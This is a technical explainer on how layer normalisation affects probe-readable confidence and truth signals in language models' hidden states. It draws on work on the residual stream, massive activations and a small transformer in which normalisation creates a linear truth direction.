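# Confidence and truthfulness in language models' hidden states, and what normalisation does to them

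## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the text. Simple classifiers trained on these vectors can often predict whether a statement the model has read is true, or whether an answer the model gives is right. Hidden states therefore seem to carry some information about how reliable the model's output is.

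In the usual design, though, a normalisation step rescales the hidden-state vector to a roughly standard size before each layer works on it, and once more before the output. A vector has a length and a direction, and this step discards the length. Suppose a model's hidden states were longer when its answer was well supported than when it was guessing. Two final states that differed only in length would still give the same output. Whether real signals of confidence and truthfulness are lost in this way depends on where in the vector they sit, and on what "signal" and "lost" mean, since researchers use both words for several different things.

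### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately. At each position, a sublayer computes a vector and adds it to the one already there.

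*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the "residual stream". At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. A sublayer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its result. That result stays in the sum unless a later sublayer adds something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads cancel earlier outputs in this way.

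The unembedding is a matrix that turns the model's final state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula, the softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities. If the unembedding received the raw state, doubling the state's length without changing its direction would double every logit. Two tokens whose logits differ by 1 have odds of about 2.7 to 1, and doubling the logits would raise the odds to about 7.4 to 1. A longer state would therefore mean a more confident prediction. This makes length look like a natural place for a confidence signal, so a step that removes length might seem to discard that signal.

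### Where normalisation sits

Most modern models use a layout called pre-norm. With h for the residual stream at one token, one layer computes:

```
a      = Attention(Norm(h))
m      = MLP(Norm(h + a))
h_next = h + a + m
```

Attention also takes in the normalised states of the earlier tokens. In the last line, the stream that goes on to the next layer contains h itself, at its original length, because normalisation acts only on the copies that the sublayers read. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more, and the unembedding receives only the normalised vector.

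The original transformer had a different layout, post-norm, which normalises the sum after each addition and so overwrites the stream. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* that post-norm models have large gradients near the output at the start of training, which makes them unstable unless training begins with very small steps. Pre-norm models do not have this problem, which largely explains why the field moved to them. Chen and Wei (2026) point out in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* that sublayers receive normalised input in both layouts. The layouts differ in the shortcut around the sublayer, which keeps the original scale only in pre-norm.

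Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and recorded the length of the vectors before and after each normalisation. In Llama-3-8B, vectors in the stream had an average length of 12.1 with a standard deviation of 3.2, about 26% of the mean, and the longest reached 549. After the normalisation that precedes attention, the average was 29.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, or 2%. The remaining variation within a layer comes from the learned gain, a set of fixed weights that stretch some coordinates more than others, so it depends on a vector's direction and not on its original length.

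A stream's length can still matter inside a pre-norm model. If two streams point the same way but have lengths 10 and 20 when they enter a feed-forward sublayer, their normalised copies are identical, so the sublayer adds the same vector to both. If that vector has length 5 and is at right angles to the streams, it turns the shorter one by about 27 degrees and the longer one by about 14, so the next layer receives two different directions. A difference in length in the middle of the network can therefore become a difference in direction later. This can't happen at the final normalisation, because no sublayer comes after it.

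Not every model follows the plain pre-norm layout. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer, while OLMo 2 normalises only the output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) instead groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2. If *LayerRoPE* is right, the sublayers of OLMo 2 receive the residual stream with its length intact, and the puzzle arises for that model mainly at the final step. DeepSeek V4 departs further from the plain layout. According to Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, it replaces the single residual stream with four parallel ones, and learned weights mix these streams and combine them into one vector before each sublayer. Most of the evidence on confidence and truthfulness comes from models with one stream.

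### What a probe measures

The standard tool for finding information in hidden states is the linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known labels and test the probe on new examples. Logistic regression, the most common kind, also turns the sum into a probability.

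*LUMOS* (2026), a study of how facts in training data affect a model's behaviour, uses a typical probing method. For each question, it takes one correct and one incorrect answer, runs the model on the question with each answer, and saves the hidden state at the last token. It trains a separate probe for every layer, keeps the layer that does best on a development set, and reports results on a test set.

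A probe's performance depends heavily on the token at which it reads the hidden state. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper about small models that check their own answers, compares a probe on the state before the model writes its answer with one on the state afterwards. On medical exam questions (MedQA), the earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and the later one 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a collection of hard reasoning tasks (BBH), the figures were 0.81 and 0.92.

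A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the hidden state's components predicts the label, but not that the model computes that sum anywhere. A probe can also fail when the information is present, if it is in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. For example, a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared components, and no fixed set of weights computes it for vectors that point in all directions.

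### Three claims about self-knowledge

People who write that a model "knows" when it is right may have any of three claims in mind.

The truth claim is that the hidden state predicts whether a statement the model reads is true. The label depends on facts about the world, so "Paris is in Germany" is labelled false whichever model reads it and whether or not that model would produce it.

The correctness claim is that the hidden state predicts whether the model's own answer is right. The label depends on the model, since one model may answer a question correctly and another may get it wrong. The LUMOS recipe is closer to the truth claim than it looks, because the experimenters supply both answers, so the label depends on the text rather than the model.

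Correctness probes can also succeed simply by recognising hard questions, which has little to do with self-knowledge. *HARISSA* tested for this with a classifier that saw only the text of the question. On BBH it scored 0.74, compared with 0.81 for the probe on the model's state before the answer. On MedQA it scored 0.53, compared with 0.63 for the probe. A good part of the BBH result could therefore come from the question alone, while the smaller MedQA result is better evidence that the state reflects what this particular model can answer.

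The use claim is that the model itself uses the information, for instance when it states how sure it is. Neither of the other claims implies this one. Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 finding that models can estimate what they know is often cited in discussions of the use claim. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone couldn't reproduce, and the model must have a representation about its own representations, beyond those it uses for the task. The second condition is demanding because computing an answer from hidden states doesn't satisfy it. A model does that when it labels a review as negative, and nobody takes this as introspection.

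In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a hidden state passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable, but nothing in it would monitor the state as such. The use claim is therefore two claims, since a model might use a confidence signal as it uses any other feature without introspecting in their sense. Ordinary use is what matters for normalisation, because a signal that no later computation can detect can't affect either kind of report.

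### Discrimination and calibration

A confidence score can be judged on its discrimination and its calibration, which are largely independent. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Calibration is how closely the scores match the proportion of answers that are right. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are right.

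Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and gives every right answer a score of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.95. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But the average score is 0.974 while accuracy is 0.6, so anyone who read the scores as probabilities of being correct would overestimate the model's accuracy. If the model instead gave every answer 0.6, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but AUROC would be 0.5 because they wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

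With the first fault, no information is lost, because a cut-off at 0.97 separates right answers from wrong ones exactly, and a user who learned this could correct the scores. With the second, no correction helps. Calibration alone, whether good or poor, is therefore weak evidence of whether a signal is present or has disappeared.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares a probe's scores with the confidence stated in Qwen3-14B's output on trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the score and the frequency of right answers, was 0.178 for the stated confidence and 0.015 for the probe. But the probe had been trained on right-or-wrong labels for 10,000 questions from the same benchmark, which teaches it the overall rate of right answers whatever else it learns.

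A similar point applies to the threshold at which a model says yes or no. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), recentring the output scores of a model with 1.7 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%. The scores already contained the information needed for this gain, but the threshold was badly placed. Some information may still be missing from the output, though. A probe trained on other kinds of problem recovered the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 trials that a 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

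AUROC is also ambiguous, because it depends on which answers are compared. If we pool answers to many questions, a score can get a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones. If we compare only right and wrong answers to the same question, the score must distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a case where the two comparisons give different results. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little across questions after accounting for question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

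### Three senses of "erased"

Normalisation erases information in the strictest sense when it maps different states to the same output, as it does with any two states that differ only in length. No readout of the normalised copy, linear or otherwise, can then tell them apart. Gupta and colleagues note that the learned gain and offset can't undo the loss, because they are the same for every vector while the discarded quantities differ from vector to vector. The original stream keeps the length, so a probe placed before the normalisation step can still measure it. The copy loses a confidence signal only if confident states differ from others in length alone, and keeps it if they also point in a somewhat different direction.

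A component can also be missing from the output because the unembedding gives it almost no weight. It survives normalisation but hardly changes any logit. The directions with almost no weight form the unembedding's effective null space. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the unembedding is concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most of them free for layers to pass information to one another. Anyone who looked only at token probabilities would miss a truth signal in the null space, but a probe on the same normalised state could easily read it.

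Finally, analysts can remove a signal themselves before they look for it, sometimes deliberately. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on one hidden state to predict whether the code a model is about to write will pass its tests. The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reaches 0.657, so the probe could be relying partly on length. As a control, the authors subtract from every dimension of the hidden state the part that prompt length explains linearly. Anything a probe finds after that is not a linear trace of prompt length, but if the model's real uncertainty grows with prompt length, the subtraction also removes some of that uncertainty signal.

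The accidental cases are harder to spot, partly because "normalising the data" can mean two different operations. *LUMOS* standardises each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread over the whole data set, which can be reversed exactly and so loses no information. Scaling each hidden state to length 1 before training a probe looks similar in code, but it removes the length of every state. If the probe then finds no confidence signal, the model's original states may still have carried one in their length.

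## What normalisation removes, and when a readout can recover it

The two normalisation methods in common use, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, both measure the size of the hidden state and divide by it. For a state h with d coordinates, the formulas are:

```
LayerNorm(h) = gain × (h − mean) / √(spread² + ε) + offset
RMSNorm(h)   = gain × h / √(size² + ε)
```

The mean and spread are the average and standard deviation of the d coordinates. The size is the root-mean-square of the coordinates, ||h||/√d. The gain and offset are learned vectors that scale and shift each coordinate separately, and ε is a small constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero.

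RMSNorm discards one number per state, its length, while LayerNorm discards two, the mean and the spread. For example, doubling (1, 2, 6) and then adding 10 to every coordinate gives (12, 14, 22). LayerNorm turns both (1, 2, 6) and (12, 14, 22) into (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) before it applies the gain and offset. RMSNorm gives different results for those two vectors, but the same result for (1, 2, 6) and (2, 4, 12).

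Because of ε, normalisation doesn't remove length completely, and short states come out slightly shorter than long ones. At length 12.1, the average in Llama-3-8B, the output falls about 0.014% short of full length. This is less than the rounding error in the 16-bit formats such models usually use, which is a few parts in a thousand. The effect would matter only for much shorter states. In the same model, a state of length 0.64 would come out about 5% short.

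### Why the loss is permanent

LayerNorm discards each vector's mean and standard deviation. The learned gain and offset can't restore them, because they differ from vector to vector while the gain and offset stay the same. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with batch normalisation, an older method that standardises each coordinate using one mean and one standard deviation computed across many vectors. A network can learn a gain and offset that exactly undo batch normalisation.

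The mean matters much less than the length. Subtracting it removes the part of h along the "uniform vector", which has 1 in every coordinate. Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between hidden states and this vector in seven models. In all but GPT-2 XL, it averaged about 90 degrees even before normalisation, with very little spread, so there was little to remove. They also trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, once with each kind of normalisation, and the angle was again about 90 degrees throughout training. Hidden states made similar angles with randomly chosen vectors, so the uniform vector doesn't seem to be special.

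When the mean of a hidden state's entries is close to zero, their standard deviation and root mean square are almost equal, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm discard practically the same information. Hidden states that are orthogonal on average to the all-ones vector may still have a small component along it, and that component might carry information. But in a LayerNorm model no sublayer can access that component, so the model's later computation couldn't use a confidence signal that a probe found there.

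### A direction with no variance

Unlike RMSNorm's output, LayerNorm's output never varies along one direction, which depends only on the gain. Subtracting the mean makes the coordinates of every state add up to zero. The gain then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, so the coordinates still add up to zero if each is first divided by that number. With a gain of (1, 2, 4), the first coordinate plus half the second plus a quarter of the third is zero for every state. The offset changes the zero to another constant, which is also the same for every state.

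Shirodkar and Narayanan checked this on 14 language and vision models with 160 million to 35 billion parameters in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026). They gave each architecture random weights, ran data through it and found the direction in which the final normalised states varied least. In all nine LayerNorm models, this direction matched the predicted one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999 (1 is a perfect match). In the five RMSNorm models, the similarity was at most 0.10. Trained models had further directions with almost no variance, which came from training rather than the formula.

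*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) describes the geometry of LayerNorm and RMSNorm before the gain and offset. LayerNorm's outputs lie in a flat hyperplane with d − 1 dimensions, so a linear probe on them has one direction it can't use, out of thousands. RMSNorm's outputs lie on a sphere of radius √d, which curves through all d dimensions, so the outputs can still vary along every fixed direction. RMSNorm removes movement towards or away from the centre, which is a different direction for each state.

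### Features keep their direction but not their scale

Researchers often treat a feature such as "this statement is true" as a fixed direction in the hidden state, with a coefficient that gives its strength. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, prove that such a direction survives LayerNorm. Suppose h = c·f + rest, where f is the feature's direction and c its coefficient. LayerNorm then acts on f in three steps:

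1. Subtracting the mean changes f into f minus its own mean. This is the same vector for every state, and it vanishes only if f lies along the uniform vector.
2. Dividing by the spread changes how long the vector is but not where it points.
3. The gain stretches each coordinate by a fixed amount, which again is the same for every state.

The feature's new direction is the same in every context, and its new coefficient is c divided by the spread of that particular state. The same argument works for RMSNorm without the first step.

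The problem is with the coefficient. The paper's main theorem, which concerns features that a linear readout can use, assumes that the unembedding acts directly on the residual stream, with no final normalisation. Saurez and colleagues also use this setup to derive that adding a multiple of f to a state shifts each logit by a predictable amount. In a real model this is only approximately true, because the addition usually changes the state's spread as well, so normalisation rescales every other part of the state.

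The same rescaling affects probes. A linear probe on the original state answers yes when w·h exceeds t, where w is its set of weights and t its threshold. Dividing both sides by the length gives an equivalent rule for the normalised state:

```
w·h > t    is the same as    w·h/||h|| > t/||h||
```

The threshold on the right now differs from state to state, while a probe that receives only the normalised state has a single threshold and no access to ||h||. Here are three invented states with t = 5:

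| State | w·h | Length | w·h divided by length | Answer of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | yes |
| B | 6 | 20 | 0.3 | yes |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | no |

No threshold on the fourth column reproduces the answers, because C falls between A and B. A and B tie for first on the original score, but B comes last after normalisation. Normalisation can therefore worsen discrimination even when it preserves the feature's direction.

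Dividing by length does no harm to a probe with threshold t in two situations. If t is zero, the probe's output depends only on the sign of w·h, which division by a positive number doesn't change. If all the states have similar lengths, t/||h|| is nearly constant and one threshold still works. In Llama-3-8B the standard deviation of the lengths was about 26% of their mean, so a threshold far from zero could cause noticeable errors. A probe trained afresh on normalised states can also learn different weights that make up for some of the loss, so how much accuracy probes lose without length has to be measured.

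### Why a linear probe can miss length before normalisation

A linear probe's failure on the original state doesn't show that length carries no signal, since no weighted sum gives the length of vectors that point in all directions. Suppose a model's uncertain states are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and its confident states are the same vectors at twice the length. Measuring length separates the two groups perfectly, but no linear probe can, because it divides the plane with a straight line. The confident states are the corners of a square that contains the uncertain ones, so any line with all four corners on one side has the uncertain states on that side too.

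But real hidden states don't spread out evenly in all directions. If they all point roughly the same way, the component along that shared direction is a good estimate of the length, and a linear probe can use it. A probe that works on the original states may therefore be using length unintentionally. To find out whether a signal depends on length, researchers have to test length by itself, then retest the states after scaling them all to the same length.

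### When the length can be recovered

Whether length survives normalisation depends on what else the state contains. For simplicity, the examples divide by ||h|| and omit RMSNorm's factor of √d, which is the same for every state.

In the simplest case, every component of the state grows by the same factor. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have lengths 5 and 10, and dividing each by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), so the original length cannot be recovered from the result.

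The outcome is different if part of the state stays the same size while the rest grows. Suppose one coordinate is always 10, and the rest of the state, which I will call the content, is at right angles to it and has length 5 or 20. Normalisation gives:

| Length of content | Total length | Reference after normalisation | Content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
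| 20 | 22.4 | 0.447 | 0.894 |

After normalisation, the previously constant coordinate takes two different values, which depend on the original length of the content. If s is the coordinate's new value, that length is 10 × √(1/s² − 1), which recovers the original 5 and 20. A constant part of the state that can be used this way is a reference component.

This can even make length easier to read. If the content points in all directions, no linear probe can separate length 5 from length 20 in the original states, for the same reason as with the square. After normalisation, a probe can separate them using one coordinate and a threshold of, say, 0.67. Small trained models can learn to use this effect to turn a difference in length into a truth direction.

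A reference component also solves the problem of the moving threshold. Suppose a probe outputs yes when w·h exceeds 5. Because the reference coordinate is always 10, this is equivalent to w·h minus half the reference coordinate being above zero. Dividing the state by its length doesn't change the sign of that difference, so the result stays the same. If the reference is exactly constant and no gain is zero, every linear probe on the original state has an exact counterpart after RMSNorm.

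The reference doesn't have to be perfectly constant. If it varies between 9 and 11, its value after normalisation lies between 0.87 and 0.91 for content of length 5, and between 0.41 and 0.48 for content of length 20, so the two ranges are still far apart. But if the reference grows in proportion to the content, its normalised value stays the same whatever the content's length. A reference of 10 beside content of length 5 and a reference of 40 beside content of length 20 both become 0.894.

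If the reference is very large, say 1,000, the total length hardly changes when the content grows from 5 to 20, so normalisation divides every state by almost the same number. The reference stays very close to 1, while the content becomes about 0.005 or 0.02, keeping its original ratio of one to four. If the state had such a component at the final normalisation, longer content would again produce larger differences between logits, and so a more confident prediction.

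### A large constant in speech models

There is some evidence that trained networks develop large constants of this kind. The Conformer is a speech-recognition model that combines a transformer with convolutions and uses LayerNorm. In *Zipformer*, Yao, Guo and colleagues (2023) observed that one channel (one coordinate of the state) in trained Conformers sometimes has a large constant value, such as 50. They argue that its purpose is to "defeat" LayerNorm by letting information about the state's length through.

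Yao and colleagues therefore designed a replacement, BiasNorm, in which the constant is built in:

```
BiasNorm(x) = x / RMS(x − b) × exp(γ)
```

RMS is the root-mean-square size, b is a learned vector and γ is a single learned number. If b is zero, this is RMSNorm with one overall gain, and the output's length doesn't depend on the length of x. If b is much larger than x, the denominator hardly changes with x, so the output's length is nearly proportional to the length of x. For example, with b = (40, −30), doubling x from (3, 4) to (6, 8) makes the output 1.97 times as long.

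In the paper's speech model, putting LayerNorm back in place of BiasNorm raised the word error rate from 2.21% to 2.29% on clean recordings and from 4.79% to 4.97% on harder ones. This is weak support for the paper's explanation because the differences are small. BiasNorm also drops the mean subtraction and replaces the separate gains with a single positive one, so the improvement may not come from length. The paper reports no test of what the large channel does in a trained Conformer, such as removing it or checking whether later layers use length. The idea that the channel exists to preserve length is an interpretation based on how large and constant it is.

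### Massive activations as a possible reference

The evidence from *Zipformer* concerns speech. In language models, an obvious candidate for a reference component is a set of extremely large values that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. These values always appear in the same few coordinates and are nearly constant. Across 100 texts, the value largest in magnitude averaged 2,557 in LLaMA2-7B, with a standard deviation of 141, and −1,278 in LLaMA2-13B, with a standard deviation of 15.

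Sun and colleagues then changed these values while the models ran. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B reduced its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. Accuracy therefore depends on the values being present, but not measurably on their small variations, as would be expected of a reference component.

The location of massive activations is a serious problem for the idea, though. They occur at the first token of a text. Some models also have them at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks, and others also have them at a few words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". A reference at the first token doesn't help recover the length of a state at another token, because the model normalises each token's state separately. Massive activations also shrink in the last few layers, just before the final normalisation.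 A probe that reads the last token of an answer might find a massive activation there if that token is a full stop, but in LLaMA2-7B only the first full stop or line break in the text has them.

Another explanation of what massive activations do has better support. Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, which then contribute a roughly constant amount to attention's output. When they trained models with an explicit constant of this kind built into attention, the massive activations no longer developed. We would expect them to develop anyway if they served as a reference for length. Sun and colleagues make no claim about length, and their results give little reason to think that massive activations preserve it at ordinary tokens.

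The same paper discusses "outlier features", which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. This makes them better placed than massive activations to serve as a reference component. But they are different coordinates, so the measurements of how constant massive activations are don't apply to them, and a large coordinate that varies with the content would be a poor reference.

### How far sublayers are blind to length

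Each sublayer of a plain pre-norm model receives only normalised states, so the length of the residual stream vector does not affect the sublayer's output, except slightly through ε. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) conclude that the model's computation depends far more on a state's direction than on its scale, and that a coordinate can become very large without much effect on the next layer.

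Normalisation hides growth in the stream only when every part grows by the same factor. The stream is a sum of many contributions, and if only one grows, the stream changes direction as well as length. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. To test whether the later layer responds to the earlier one, they rescaled only the earlier layer's contribution in the later layer's input, from zero to twice its normal size.

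The later layer's output changed almost in proportion to the earlier contribution. Doubling that contribution made the later layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it weakened the opposition, and in some early layers the cosine similarity became positive. Patrawala and colleagues don't discuss normalisation here, but their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, normalises the input to each sublayer, so the later layer must have responded to the change in the stream's direction. If a layer encodes confidence by writing more strongly along some direction, then later layers can detect it, even though they can't detect the stream's total length.

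A sublayer could still change the stream's length alone. It receives the stream's direction as input, so it could add a vector that points the same way, lengthening the stream without turning it. The next sublayer would then receive the same input as if nothing had been added.

Even then, the network can recover the length if more layers follow. In the earlier example of two streams with lengths 10 and 20, the sublayer adds a vector of length 5 to both, which acts as a reference component. After normalisation, this component has size 0.447 in the shorter stream and 0.243 in the longer one. The length is therefore unavailable to only one sublayer at a time, except at the final normalisation, where it is lost permanently.

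A state's length can also influence what a model learns, even where it has no effect on the next sublayer's output. Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change at each point in the network would affect the error. When a gradient passes back through a normalisation step, it shrinks in proportion to the state's length, so doubling the length roughly halves the gradient. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing large coordinates, one at a time, from the token that attracts the most surplus attention. The gradient multiplied by the state's length stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. A systematic difference in length between two groups of states could therefore be a by-product of training rather than information that later layers use.

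## A small trained model in which normalisation creates a truth direction

If part of a hidden state stays constant, normalisation can turn a difference in length into a difference in direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer in which this happens with true and false statements. A linear probe can separate the two kinds of statement perfectly only after normalisation.

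### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Language models train mainly by predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why they would represent truth. Ravfogel and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that in ordinary text true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that can detect the first falsehood will predict the second one better.

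They checked the hypothesis on MAVEN-FACT, a collection of English Wikipedia articles in which annotators labelled the factuality of each event mentioned. Of the 71,274 mentions labelled as certain, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these labels were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reports that a planned strike did not take place, the strike is still labelled certain-false. The check therefore shows that events reported as not having happened cluster in the same articles, but it doesn't show that false claims do.

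### The data and the model

Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Each subject has one correct attribute, just as France has one capital, Paris. With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are random.

A model that checks the first attribute can therefore predict the second one better. It should put all its probability on the attribute it has stored for the second subject if the first pair was correct, and spread its probability evenly if it was not. With very many possible attributes, checking saves an average of 1 bit per sequence when half the sequences are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are true, and 0.08 bits when 99% are true.

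The model has one attention layer and no feed-forward network. Attention is fixed, so that each position takes a plain average over all the tokens so far:

```
state  = token + position + average of W(token + position)
output = unembedding × state / ||state||
```

Every token has one coordinate as an input and another as an output, and each position has its own coordinate. The unembedding uses only the output coordinates. Training changes only the matrix W, which determines what each token contributes to the average.

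### How a matching pair cancels

Ravfogel and colleagues trained this model on 20 facts, with 80% of sequences true, and found a regular pattern in W. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the two tokens contribute:

```
France:  − α1 × France(input)  + β1 × Paris(output)
Paris:   + α2 × France(input)  − β2 × Paris(output)
```

The four coefficients are positive. The contribution of "France" raises the logit of "Paris", its stored attribute. The contribution of "Paris" points the opposite way, so the two at least partly cancel when they occur together. If "Rome" follows "France" instead, the second contribution involves Italy and Rome, and nothing cancels. The squared length of the sum is therefore smaller for a matching pair than for a mismatched one, by 2α1α2 + 2β1β2.

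Suppose all four coefficients are 1. A true pair then leaves nothing, while a false pair leaves four components of length 1 at right angles to each other, which have a combined length of 2. If the state also contains a fixed component of length 2, at right angles to the rest, normalisation gives:

| First pair | Length left by the pair | Total length | Fixed component after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
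| True | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False | 2 | 2.83 | 0.71 |

Before normalisation, the fixed component is 2 in both cases, so it carries no information about truth. After normalisation, a threshold of 0.85 on that component separates true from false.

This example simplifies the paper's construction, in which the fixed component is the position vector, with length 1. The state there also includes the current token's own vector, and averaging over two tokens halves the contributions. With the same coefficients, the position component becomes 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. The paper's proof omits the halving when it computes these lengths, so its formula gives a margin of 0.149 for this case instead of the correct 0.065. The separation doesn't depend on this error.

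### What the theorems prove

Theorem 2 concerns the state at the first attribute and assumes that W has the pattern above. No linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones without normalisation, but a linear probe can separate them after normalisation whenever 2α1α2 + 2β1β2 is nonzero, which is always true if the coefficients are positive.

The proof of the first part needs only four statements, two true (France–Paris and Italy–Rome) and two false (France–Rome and Italy–Paris). Without normalisation, each statement's hidden state is the sum of a vector that depends on the subject and a vector that depends on the attribute. The hidden states of the two true statements therefore have the same sum as those of the two false statements. Any linear probe gives the true statements the same total score as the false ones, so it can't place both true statements above a threshold and both false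 ones below it.

This argument holds for any W, because it requires only that the subject and the attribute contribute separately. Before normalisation, the model has no nonlinear step that combines them. Normalisation is such a step, since it divides the whole state by a length that depends on both tokens.

In the second part, the proof uses the position coordinate as its probe. The unembedding gives that coordinate no weight, so this truth direction can't affect the output. Truth affects the output in another way, described in Theorem 1.

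Theorem 1 concerns the state at the second subject, where the model predicts the final attribute. It again assumes the pattern in W, and its proof assumes that the two subjects differ and that the first attribute isn't the correct answer for the second subject. After a true pair, the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by at least the smaller of β1 and β2, divided by three times the length of the state. After a false pair, the first subject's stored attribute gets the same logit as the correct answer, so the lead is zero.

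Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the sharper prediction to the shorter vector, which normalisation scales up. But cancellation also removes the competing answer, and it would do so with the same W even if the model had no normalisation. With all coefficients at 1 and the position vectors' contributions left out, the correct answer's normalised component is 0.27 after a true pair and 0.24 after a false one. The shorter vector thus raises the correct answer's logit by only 13%, while the competing answer's component falls from 0.24 after a false pair to zero after a true one. The effect of length grows with the weights. If all coefficients are 3, the correct answer's component is 0.71 after a true pair, 73% more than the 0.41 after a false one.

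### Why training leads to cancellation

Normalisation also helps explain how W gets its pattern. Theorem 3 covers three large gradient steps in a version of the model without position vectors.

1. The first step trains the model to predict an attribute from its subject. "France" begins to contribute to the output coordinate for "Paris".
2. The second step has the same goal. Because of normalisation, the logit of "Paris" now depends on its share of the whole vector, so training can raise it by shrinking the rest. "France" begins to subtract its own input coordinate.
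3. The third step trains the model to predict the second attribute. What remains of the first pair makes the vector longer without helping the prediction. "Paris" begins to contribute the opposite of what "France" contributes, which shortens the vector.

The theorem holds even if every training sequence is true, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that the small model still learned both the sharper predictions and the linear separation in that case. In this model, the ability to detect falsehoods is a by-product of removing irrelevant material from the state. But Theorem 3 doesn't quite explain the probe in Theorem 2, because it leaves out the position vectors the probe relies on.

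### Models with all parameters trained

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained the embeddings and attention as well. Their main model had one layer and hidden states with 256 coordinates. The training data covered 512 subjects, and 99% of the sequences were true. They trained linear probes on equal numbers of true and false sequences and repeated each run with five random seeds.

Learning had two phases. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and gave the stored attribute a probability of about 1, even after a false pair. A truth direction appeared abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the probability of the stored attribute after a false pair began to fall, as it should if the model uses whether the first pair is true.

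Probes on the second subject's state in this model succeeded only after normalisation, and before it they did no better than always guessing the more common class. This is the most direct evidence that normalisation creates a truth direction in a trained network. The cancellation took a somewhat different form, because the embeddings of a subject and its attribute had themselves become roughly opposite along their main axis of variation.

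The results don't fully match the theory. The theory predicts that true pairs leave shorter vectors, which should lie closer to the origin, but the paper describes the true states as having the larger variance. The signal also appears later than the theory predicts. Theorem 2 is about the first attribute, where Ravfogel and colleagues found little signal, with AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62 across models of different widths trained on 512 to 4,096 facts. At the second subject, AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.96 for models with at least 64 coordinates, but about 0.5 for those with 32. A model that learns its own attention can compare the first pair at the second subject, where the result is useful, and doesn't need to do so earlier.

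Deeper models sometimes made the comparison earlier. In four of five runs with three layers, the truth signal first appeared at the first attribute, and a later layer copied it to the second subject.

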